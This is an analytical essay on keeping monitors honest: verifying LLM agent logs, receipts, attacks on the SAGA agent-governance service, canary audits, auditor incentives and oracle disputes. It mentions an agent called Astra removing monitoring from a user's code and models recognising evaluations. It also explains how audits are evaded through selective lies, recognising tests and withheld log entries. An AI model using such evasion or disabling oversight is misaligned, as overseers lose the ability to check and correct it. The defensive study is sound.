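The most direct way to check an observer is to make its model repeatable. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system that replays signed records to work out which agents were responsible for an accident. The replay is exact only with fixed model weights, fixed seeds and a server that runs one replay at a time and nothing else. Enforcing a fixed order of arithmetic normally makes a graphics processor much slower. *LLM-42* (2026) tries to avoid this slowdown by generating text as usual, verifying it afterwards, and going back if there is a mismatch. For models that other companies host, *Audita* instead uses repeated runs to estimate statistically whether removing a particular command would have reduced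 the risk of the accident.

Another approach is to record the model's answers and reuse them. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), the system stores each model response under a hash of the full request, and a replay retrieves it without calling the model again. The replay gives the same result every time and shows whether the surrounding software handled the response correctly, but it doesn't show that the model gave that response. If F's firm had replaced the response before recording it, the replay would reproduce the forgery.

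Karvonen and colleagues address that question by giving the checker the same seed as the company running the model. The checker runs the recorded text through a trusted copy of the model to see which token the copy would have produced at each position. Over 98 per cent of tokens match when the company is honest, and where they don't, there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished the full model from a cheaper version with heavily rounded weights. Small changes in settings were harder to detect when the two sides used different hardware. The checker also needs the model's weights, which rules out most outsiders if the model is proprietary.

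A looser test is whether two answers mean the same thing. In the data-processing tasks of *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), the wording varied about 1 to 7 per cent of the time with randomness turned off, but a language model judged more than 99 per cent of outputs equivalent. This test may be good enough for finding errors, but it gives much weaker evidence against an accused party than PeerReview's replay, because the accused can dispute the model's judgement, and the model is another observer that somebody has to trust.

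Reruns are harder to interpret when agents use tools. According to *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a live rerun can differ because the agent changed or because the tools returned something new. Reusing the recorded tool outputs removes the second cause, but the agent may make a call that has no recorded output. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, offers four kinds of replay with different guarantees. Like a monitor that abstains, it favours refusing a replay that the recording can't support over silently running a weaker one.

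Only the replay part of PeerReview has this problem. The signed hashes and the check for a single log work no matter what produces the messages, so reviewers of a language-model agent can still establish what it sent and received. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that reviewers can then compare the log with explicit rules instead of replaying it, much as a monitor does. The problem is also a reason to build observers from ordinary software where possible, since a program that only forwards payment notices can be predictable even if the agent is not.

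### Receipts from the other side

Under PeerReview, a node must keep an honest log, and the penalty for not doing so is exposure. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) starts from the view that the service receiving an agent's request should write the record, rather than the agent or the company operating it, because the service was present and the agent doesn't control it.

The proposed protocol, Sello, works like this:

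1. The agent carries a signed access token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The agent can't substitute another key without invalidating the signature.
2. The agent presents the token to a service along with a request. The service checks the token, then carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
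4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs the result with its own key, and sends it to a public log with log witnesses.
5. The owner searches the log for receipts marked with the hash of the token. For each one, the owner checks the inclusion proof and the service's signature, and then decrypts it.

A valid receipt proves that somebody with the service's key stated that the service received this request under this token and gave this result. An agent can't forge or alter a receipt, even with help from the company that operates the agent. The owner can also compare the receipts with the agent's account. If the agent claims to have made a call and there is no receipt for it, either the claim is false or the receipts are incomplete.

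The protocol sensibly has owners accept or reject receipts from a revoked key according to when the log added them, because a thief with a service's key can write any date on a forged receipt but can't backdate its log entry. Forgeries that enter the log before anyone revokes the key still pass.

In Figuera's tests on a laptop, a service took about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and an owner took about 0.28 milliseconds to check one. Each signed receipt was 467 bytes. These times don't include contacting a public log over the network, although a service could do that after answering the agent.

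The protocol protects an owner against its own agent and operator, but a contract monitor needs to check the owner too. Suppose Heathhedge's purchasing agent orders parts from Cmans, and Cmans issues a receipt. Only Heathhedge, the firm with something to hide, can decrypt it. Figuera suggests encrypting receipts for a regulator as well, and the parties could encrypt a copy for their monitor in the same way.

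Cmans might also help its customer by issuing a false receipt. Figuera's protocol can't detect this kind of collusion from one receipt. If a real order would also have involved a bank and a carrier, the absence of their receipts would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove collusion.

Only participating services issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Services have little reason to do the extra work for somebody else's benefit. Until most of them issue receipts, a missing receipt is evidence of almost nothing, because the most likely explanation is that the service never issues any.

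Some actions have no receiving party. An agent that deletes a file on its own machine calls no outside service. The Astra agent that removed monitoring from a user's code would have called none either, unless the code was stored elsewhere. The owner then sees the same empty log as if the agent had done nothing. Figuera sketches a partial remedy in which certain services would issue receipts at regular intervals, whether or not the agent called them. A missing receipt would reveal that someone was blocking receipts, but the scheme still wouldn't reveal a purely local action.

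Even when receipts exist, the log's operator may not return all of them to the owner. If the log holds twenty receipts and the operator returns only ten, those ten still pass every check. To rule this out, the owner could download the whole log, ask services to use several independent logs, or require the operator to sign a statement that its answer is complete. Sello's first version does none of these by default, so an owner whose receipts are all valid may still be missing some.

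### When the trusted party itself is compromised

Sometimes a central service is too useful to give up. SAGA, a system for governing AI agents, has a central service called the Provider. Users register with it under a verified identity, register their agents, and set rules about who may contact those agents. An agent that wants to reach another asks the Provider, which checks the rules and, if they allow it, supplies the contact details and a one-time key. Unlike an observer, the Provider also makes decisions, but everyone relies on its answers as they would on an observer's reports.

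SAGA's designers assumed that the Provider was honest. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, assume instead that an attacker controls part of it. They carried out 16 attacks and sorted the damage into six categories:

- Legitimate users can't join the system.
- Agents operate without a real person who answers for them.
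- Private data leaks, including email addresses and login details.
- Owners can't update their agents or shut them down.
- Agents contact others that they are forbidden to reach.
- Agents can't contact others that they are allowed to reach.

Replacing the compromised software usually restores normal service, but it can't recall leaked data or undo a forbidden contact. The categories can also combine. For example, an agent that nobody is accountable for does more harm if it can reach anyone.

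Laws and colleagues compare four protected versions of SAGA. The throughput figures in the table refer to the most common type of request.

| Protection | What it does about false or blocked answers | Throughput compared with ordinary SAGA | What the users must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Prevents them | About 1% | That the attacker controls fewer than a third of the copies |
| Passive monitoring | Detects them after a short delay | About 95% | The traffic records, the view of the database, and the program that compares them |
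| Canary audits | Detects some of them | About 85% | That the Provider can't recognise the tests |
| Hybrid | Prevents them for selected agents and detects them for the rest | Depends on the mix | The assumptions of replication for some agents and of monitoring for others |

*Replication* runs the Provider's functions on several machines that must agree on each answer, using the 3f + 1 threshold. It is the only one of the four that stops a false answer for everyone before it does harm. The 1 per cent figure is only a rough guide to its effect on speed, because the speed tests compared two different database products and ran everything on one computer. They also replicated only the database, so a complete version would probably be slower still.

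*Passive monitoring* compares the requests and responses that pass through the Provider with the changes in its database. If an owner shuts down an agent and the Provider confirms it, a matching change should appear in the database within a time limit, which the researchers set at 100 milliseconds. A shorter limit would cause false alarms when entries are slow, and a longer one would give an attacker more time. The controller is the part of the Provider that handles requests. In a one-minute test with a dishonest controller, monitoring detected every attack.

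That result depends on accurate records from both sides. The program that compares the records is itself an observer, and here the users must ultimately trust the cloud operator who runs it. That is reasonable if they fear a break-in at the Provider, but much less so if they fear the cloud operator.

*Canary audits* need no access to the Provider's machines. A user who doesn't trust the Provider sends it test requests with known correct answers. The user might try to register with invalid credentials, which the Provider should refuse, or shut down a test agent and then try to contact it. Other tests use one pair of agents that are allowed to communicate and another pair that aren't. A wrong answer reveals a fault, though not always whether the controller or the database caused it. The 85 per cent figure comes from a test in which audits made up a quarter of all requests, so less frequent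 auditing should add less overhead.

The *hybrid* splits the Provider into separate parts that each serve some of the users. Agents with sensitive data go to a replicated part and the others to monitored ones. With one replicated part and nine monitored ones, the Provider's share of the delay in setting up a contact averaged 0.63 seconds, compared with 0.32 for ordinary SAGA and 2.45 for full replication. But agents on the replicated part still wait about as long as under full replication. That may be acceptable, because the language models in the same test ran for between 8 and 34 seconds on each task.

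None of the four versions stops the Provider from leaking private data. A machine can answer correctly every time and still copy the data to someone else, and replication puts the data on more machines. The tests of monitoring and auditing left out attacks on identity checks, so they don't show how well either would detect unaccountable agents in practice.

### How many lies a canary check will catch

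Suppose a share *q* of the requests an observer receives are canary checks, and the observer can't distinguish them from real requests. Whenever it gives a false answer, there is a probability q that it has answered a canary and will be caught. The probability that one false answer escapes is 1 − q. If each false answer is independent of the others, the probability that all *m* of them escape is (1 − q)ᵐ. The probability of catching at least one is therefore

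1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If 2 per cent of requests are canaries and the observer gives 100 false answers, the probability that at least one of those answers is to a canary is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

| False answers | 1% of requests are canaries | 2% are canaries | 10% are canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

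A small share of canaries is enough to expose an observer that lies often, but offers almost no protection against a single lie. If the bank lies only once, about a payment of a million euros, it has a 98 per cent chance of escaping detection when 2 per cent of its reports are checked.

Laws and colleagues tested their audits against a dishonest controller that corrupted 30 per cent of requests. Three relevant checks every 15 seconds should detect a corrupted request about 3.6 times a minute, which is close to what they observed. If the controller corrupted only 1 per cent of requests, the same schedule would take more than eight minutes on average to detect the first one.

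The calculation also fails if the observer can recognise the tests. If it recognises half of them and answers those honestly, a 2 per cent check works like a 1 per cent check, and the chance of catching at least one of 100 false answers falls from 87 to 63 per cent. If it recognises them all, the chance is zero. Laws and colleagues therefore advise auditors to use the same software as ordinary users, connect from similar networks, and vary the timing and content of their tests. Disguising the tests may be harder when the observer is a language model, since some recent models show signs of recognising when they are being evaluated.

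An observer that lies about only one customer can escape detection without recognising any tests. The simulated controller chose its victims indiscriminately, so an audit using invented accounts is suited to detecting it. If S bribes the bank to hide only F's payments, tests on other accounts will never reveal it. F could test the bank by making extra payments to S under its own name and checking whether the bank reports them. But F would need the bank's signed acknowledgement to convince anyone else that a test had failed, and the bank could pass by reporting small payments and hiding only large ones. Some of F's tests would therefore have to be as large as the payments S wants hidden.

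## Can payment and appointment rules keep observers honest?

Canary checks will probably miss a bank that lies only once, but they might still discourage it from lying, provided that it would lose enough if caught. Let *g* be what the observer gains from a lie, *p* the chance of detection and *L* the penalty. Lying doesn't pay if

p × L > g

If an observer gains 1,000 euros from a lie and has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 1,000 / 0.05 = 20,000 euros to make lying unprofitable on average, assuming the observer keeps the gain when caught. If it has to give the money back, the penalty need only exceed 19,000 euros. For a lie worth a million euros with a 2 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 50 million euros if the observer keeps the gain.

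The inequality suggests that an employer can save money by checking the observer less often and punishing more heavily, a trade-off that the economist Gary Becker described in 1968. But an observer can't lose more than it has, a problem economists call limited liability. A fine of 20,000 euros deters an inspector with savings of 8,000 no more than a fine of 8,000 would, so the chance of detection has to exceed 12.5 per cent instead of 5. The employer can ask for a deposit, which guarantees that the money is there but excludes observers who can't afford it.

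Heavy penalties are also hard on honest observers who make mistakes. If 1 per cent of an honest inspector's reports are wrong, checking 5 per cent of reports with a fine of 20,000 euros per error costs the inspector an average of 10 euros per report. Checking 1 per cent with a fine of 100,000 euros costs the same on average, but a single mistake, if caught, could bankrupt the inspector.

The gain from a lie can also be too large for a fixed penalty to deter. A fine of 20,000 that deters a lie worth 1,000 won't deter one worth 5,000, and a single report can be worth much more if many contracts depend on it. Even if the observer gains nothing from the lie itself, someone who does can bribe it. The bank in the purchase contract has no stake in whether F has paid, but if hiding a default is worth 50,000 to F, F can offer the bank most of that. F could also bribe whoever checks the bank, which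 would lower the chance of detection.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required certain polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The auditor, acting as an observer, measures pollution at the plant and reports to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which decides whether to act. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

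An auditor caught filing false reports could lose its licence, but hardly anyone checked the reports, so *p* was close to zero. Plants could also look for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors apparently often skipped some of the measurements.

In a two-year field experiment with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need an audit, kept 240 under the old rules, and randomly selected the other 233 for new ones:

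- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

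Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' accuracy in the two groups. For airborne particles, auditors under the old rules reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they showed compliance without attracting attention.

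| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particles: auditors' readings between 75 and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particles: colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules, so the new rules didn't simply attract more honest auditors.

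Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. Plants slightly above the limit had little to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of such cases, compared with more than 70 per cent of cases at over ten times the limit.

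The estimate for emissions is less certain than the one for false reports, because a few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers give good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because the researchers introduced it as a package and had too few plants to test the parts separately. They also expected the parts to depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and still write a false report. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract customers. And if the fee didn't cover the work, a randomly assigned auditor might still skip the measurements.

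The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, but the pay began at the same time for every plant under the new rules, so something else might have contributed. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a surprise visit from the colleges.

The bonus was probably too small to keep auditors honest on its own. The best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more per audit than the worst-paid, and a plant facing closure could easily offer more. Auditors may have been more worried about losing future work.

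The reports improved, but around 30 per cent of plants in each group still filed no audit in a given year. The results suggest that under the old rules these plants included some of the dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues also acknowledge the risk that the colleges could collude with the auditors they check, and two years may be too short for this to start.

Gujarat's regulator issued guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that India's new national rules also provide for it. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in how authority is allocated could still undermine auditors' credibility. The experiment tested random assignment only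 in combination with central payment and repeat measurements, so it only weakly supports adopting random assignment alone.

### Making bribes harder to price

A plant that can't choose its auditor can still try to bribe the one it is assigned. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) study how to make bribery more difficult by varying the observer's reward at random and keeping it secret from the agent.

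Suppose F gains 3,000 euros by breaking a rule and has to pay 12,000 if an inspector proves it. The inspector gets a bonus of 2,000 for the proof. If F knows this, it can offer the inspector slightly more to stay silent and still keep nearly 1,000. To make the breach unprofitable, the inspector's employer has to raise the bonus to 3,000.

Now suppose the bonus is 3,000 in a quarter of cases and zero in the rest, and only the inspector knows which applies. If F offers a token bribe, the inspector refuses it a quarter of the time, which costs F 3,000 on average. If F offers 3,000, the inspector always accepts, but the bribe uses up F's whole gain. F makes no profit either way, and the average bonus is only 750.

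The saving disappears if the inspector can show F what the bonus is, because F can then offer a token bribe most of the time and 3,000 only when necessary. Ortner and Chassang find that whether random rewards are the best policy depends on what private information the parties already have.

An agent can also threaten an observer. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) considers an observer whose reports nobody can verify and who may face retaliation. If inspectors visit the agent only after a complaint, the agent can infer from a visit that somebody complained. If they sometimes visit without one, the agent can't be sure, so the observer is safer, but the employer has to send inspectors on some unnecessary visits.

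### Paying for the answer to a secret test

An observer may also not bother to look. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, a working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who employs Bob to check every night whether the money in the till matches the bills. Rahman calls Bob a monitor, but Bob is an observer in the usual sense, since he only reports to Ann.

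Simple ways of paying Bob fail. If Ann pays a bonus whenever he reports a mismatch, he will report one every night without counting. If she pays a bonus when he reports none, he will never report one. A flat wage removes his reason to lie, but also his reason to count.

In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which answer will earn his pay unless he counts the money.

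Suppose counting costs Bob the equivalent of 10 euros in effort, and Ann tests him by taking money from the till on one night in ten. If Bob always reported that the till is correct without counting, he would save 10 euros a night but lose the payment for test nights. Counting is therefore better for him only if that payment exceeds 10 / 0.1 = 100 euros. He could also report a mismatch every night without counting, and Ann must pay more than 10 / 0.9, or about 11 euros, on ordinary nights to prevent that. If she tests him only one night in a hundred, the payment for test nights has to exceed 1,000 euros. As in the deterrence inequality, fewer checks require larger sums, so a limit on what Ann can pay sets a minimum for how often she must test.

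A drawback of the contract is that Bob isn't paid for truthfully reporting a mismatch if a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann takes nothing. He can still expect to earn more by reporting mismatches than by hiding them, provided that tests are common enough compared with thefts. If Ann pays 101 euros on test nights and 12 on others, hiding a mismatch becomes more profitable only when thefts are more than about eight times as common as tests.

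Organisations already use similar tests. Rahman mentions that the US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on airport inspectors' X-ray screens, and that Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes in images whose quality is known. These are canary checks, and Rahman adds a theory of how to pay for the answers and when the payments can work.

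In a more general version, an employer usually tells a worker to work but occasionally tells him in secret to be idle. The observer is paid only if its report matches the instruction. The main weakness is collusion. If the worker reveals the instruction, the observer can report it without looking. Rahman shows how to change the payments so that the worker gains nothing by giving the information away, but with only one worker and one observer, no payment scheme can stop the observer from buying it. Everyone ignoring the instructions is also an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

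Someone independent also has to run the test. In the purchase contract, the manager could secretly tell F to hold back a payment and reward the bank only if it reported the money missing. F and S couldn't run the test because each has a stake in the result. S would also notice the missing money and might warn the bank.

### Paying observers for predicting each other

Secret tests work only if somebody knows the right answer. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposes a method called *peer prediction* for cases where nobody does. It pays an observer according to how well its report predicts another observer's report.

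Rewarding observers only for agreeing with each other isn't enough to keep them honest. Suppose two inspectors separately examine an engine that Heathhedge has repaired. They know from experience that 90 per cent of repairs are sound, and each inspector judges correctly 80 per cent of the time. An inspector who finds a fault should expect the other to report "sound" with a probability of about 62 per cent, because most repairs are sound and the fault may be a misjudgement. If the inspectors are paid only for agreeing, the one who finds a fault can therefore expect to earn more by reporting "sound".

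Peer prediction corrects for this by treating each report as a forecast. An inspector who finds the repair sound should expect the other to report "sound" with a probability of 0.784, and one who finds a fault should expect it with a probability of 0.615. The designer therefore converts a report of "sound" into the forecast q = 0.784 and a report of "faulty" into q = 0.615. A suitable payment in euros is

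100 × (1 − (x − q)²)

where x is 1 if the other inspector reports "sound" and 0 otherwise. This is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster earns the most on average by giving the probability they actually believe.

| An inspector's report | Payment if the other reports "sound" | Payment if the other reports "faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 95.3 | 38.6 |
| Faulty | 85.2 | 62.1 |

If the other inspector is honest, an inspector who finds a fault earns 76.3 euros on average for reporting it (0.615 × 85.2 + 0.385 × 62.1) and 73.5 for hiding it. One who finds the repair sound earns 83.1 for saying so and 80.2 for lying, so honesty is an equilibrium.

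But honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If both inspectors always report "sound" without looking at the engine, each earns 95.3 euros, and one who switched to "faulty" would earn only 85.2. This equilibrium pays better than honesty, which earns 81.3 on average. If both always report "faulty", each earns 62.1, and one who switched would get 38.6. In both cases the reports contain no information about the engine, but neither inspector has a reason to change alone.

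The incentive to inspect is also small. If the other inspector is honest, an inspector who skips the inspection and always reports "sound" earns 80.6 euros on average, only about 0.7 euros less than by inspecting. If an inspection costs 50 euros in time and effort, the designer has to multiply the differences between the payments by nearly 70 to make inspecting worthwhile. Larger differences also make bribery more expensive, but they don't remove the uninformative equilibria.

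The designer needs to know the 90 and 80 per cent figures fairly accurately, and the inspectors have to believe them too. The method also penalises an inspector for honestly reporting unusual knowledge. If an inspector finds a crack but thinks there is more than a 70 per cent chance that the other will miss it and report "sound", reporting "sound" pays more. Correlated errors cause a similar problem, since two inspectors who expect to be misled in the same way earn more by repeating the error than by correcting it.

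*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) uses several tasks to deal with the simplest uninformative equilibria. An observer earns money for agreeing with another on the same task, minus an amount for how often their reports agree on different tasks. Two inspectors who always report "sound" agree as often on different tasks as on the same one, so they earn nothing. They could still earn money by arranging to base their reports on something irrelevant that both can see, such as whether the engine's serial number is odd.

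### When agents monitor one another

In an open system, where agents can come and go, using the agents themselves as observers may take the fewest resources. They are often nearby, but their own goals may conflict with monitoring, as the survey *Monitoring norms* (2018) points out. Checking another agent takes effort, and most of the benefit goes to others.

Alechina, Halpern, Kash and Logan (2016), in *Decentralised norm monitoring in open multi-agent systems*, look for ways to reward agents for monitoring with tokens that circulate within the system. On a website where agents post material, for example, an agent could earn tokens by checking others' posts and spend them on posting its own. The system then doesn't need an outside budget for monitoring.

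How well a reward for finding violations sustains checking depends on whether the violations are accidental or deliberate. Suppose a check costs an agent 1 token's worth of effort and the agent earns 20 tokens for each violation it finds. Checking is worthwhile as long as more than 5 per cent of posts break the rules. If accidental violations occur in a steady 10 per cent of posts, agents have a lasting reason to check everything. But if agents break the rules on purpose, effective checking deters them, violations fall below 5 per cent, and checking stops being worthwhile, so violations rise again. The reward can therefore keep deliberate violations rare, but it can't eliminate them.

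Paying for every check, whatever it finds, would avoid that problem but recreate Bob's, because an agent could claim to have checked a post without reading it. If agents are rewarded for finding violations, somebody must also confirm that each violation is real, which is hard when the rule is vague. *Incentivising monitoring in open normative systems*, a 2017 follow-up by the same four researchers, considers communities such as Wikipedia, where members may reasonably disagree about borderline cases, and combines tokens with ideas from peer prediction.

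### Blockchain oracles and the Polymarket dispute

F and S could write their purchase contract as a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that automatically releases money when its conditions are met. The program can't look up outside facts, so it relies on an *oracle*, an observer that reports them to the blockchain. A false report can be especially costly here, because the program pays out immediately and usually nobody can reverse the payment.

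Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, used an oracle called UMA to settle many of its markets. Somebody proposed an answer and put down a deposit. If nobody disputed the answer in time, it stood. If somebody did and the dispute continued, holders of UMA's tokens voted, and those who had committed more tokens had more votes. Voters on the winning side earned rewards, and those on the losing side lost a small part of the tokens they had committed.

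Voters thus had a reason to vote for what they expected the majority to choose, which is the truth if everyone expects the others to be honest. But the penalty falls on anyone who disagrees with the result, whether or not the result is true. A group with a majority of the votes can therefore lie without penalty while the honest minority pays. In the deterrence inequality, the group's expected penalty is zero.

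In March 2025, UMA's voters settled a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. They chose "Yes", although the two countries did not sign a deal until 30 April. Press reports put the total bets at about 7 million dollars. This figure counts all trading, so the amount that anyone could gain from a false result was probably much smaller.

Critics accused one large token holder of manipulating the vote by using three accounts to cast about 5 million votes, roughly a quarter of the total. Others suggested that UMA's regular large voters, who did not bet on Polymarket, backed the answer they expected to win so that they would collect rewards and avoid the penalty.

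Polymarket conceded that the result went against its users' expectations and its own clarification of the rules. It called the situation "unprecedented" and promised to work with UMA to prevent a repeat, but refused refunds, saying the market itself hadn't failed.

A manipulator with a quarter of the votes would still have needed many others to vote the same way. The reward for agreement gives other voters a reason to do so once they expect "Yes" to win, so the two explanations are compatible. The blockchain records how each account voted, but not who controlled it, whether that person had also placed a bet, or why they voted that way. The wording of the question may also have contributed, since two governments can be said to agree before they sign anything.

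An attacker may not need many tokens. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's 2015 blog post *The P + epsilon Attack* describes a bribe that costs the attacker nothing if it succeeds. Suppose voters earn 10 euros for agreeing with the majority and nothing otherwise. The attacker promises to pay 11 euros to everyone who votes "Yes", but only if "Yes" loses.

| A voter's choice | Earnings if "Yes" wins | Earnings if "No" wins |
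|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10 | 11 |
| No | 0 | 10 |

A voter now earns more by voting "Yes", however the others vote. If all voters follow their financial interest, "Yes" wins and the attacker owes nothing. But the attacker needs enough money to make the promise believable, and voters who care about the truth or the long-term value of their tokens may refuse to vote "Yes".

In August 2025, UMA's token holders approved a change that restricted who could propose answers for Polymarket's markets. The initial list of 37 approved addresses included staff of Polymarket and of the company behind UMA, as well as users with a record of accurate proposals. This should reduce careless or premature proposals. But anyone could still dispute an answer, and token holders still decided the disputes, so the change did not address the concentration of votes.
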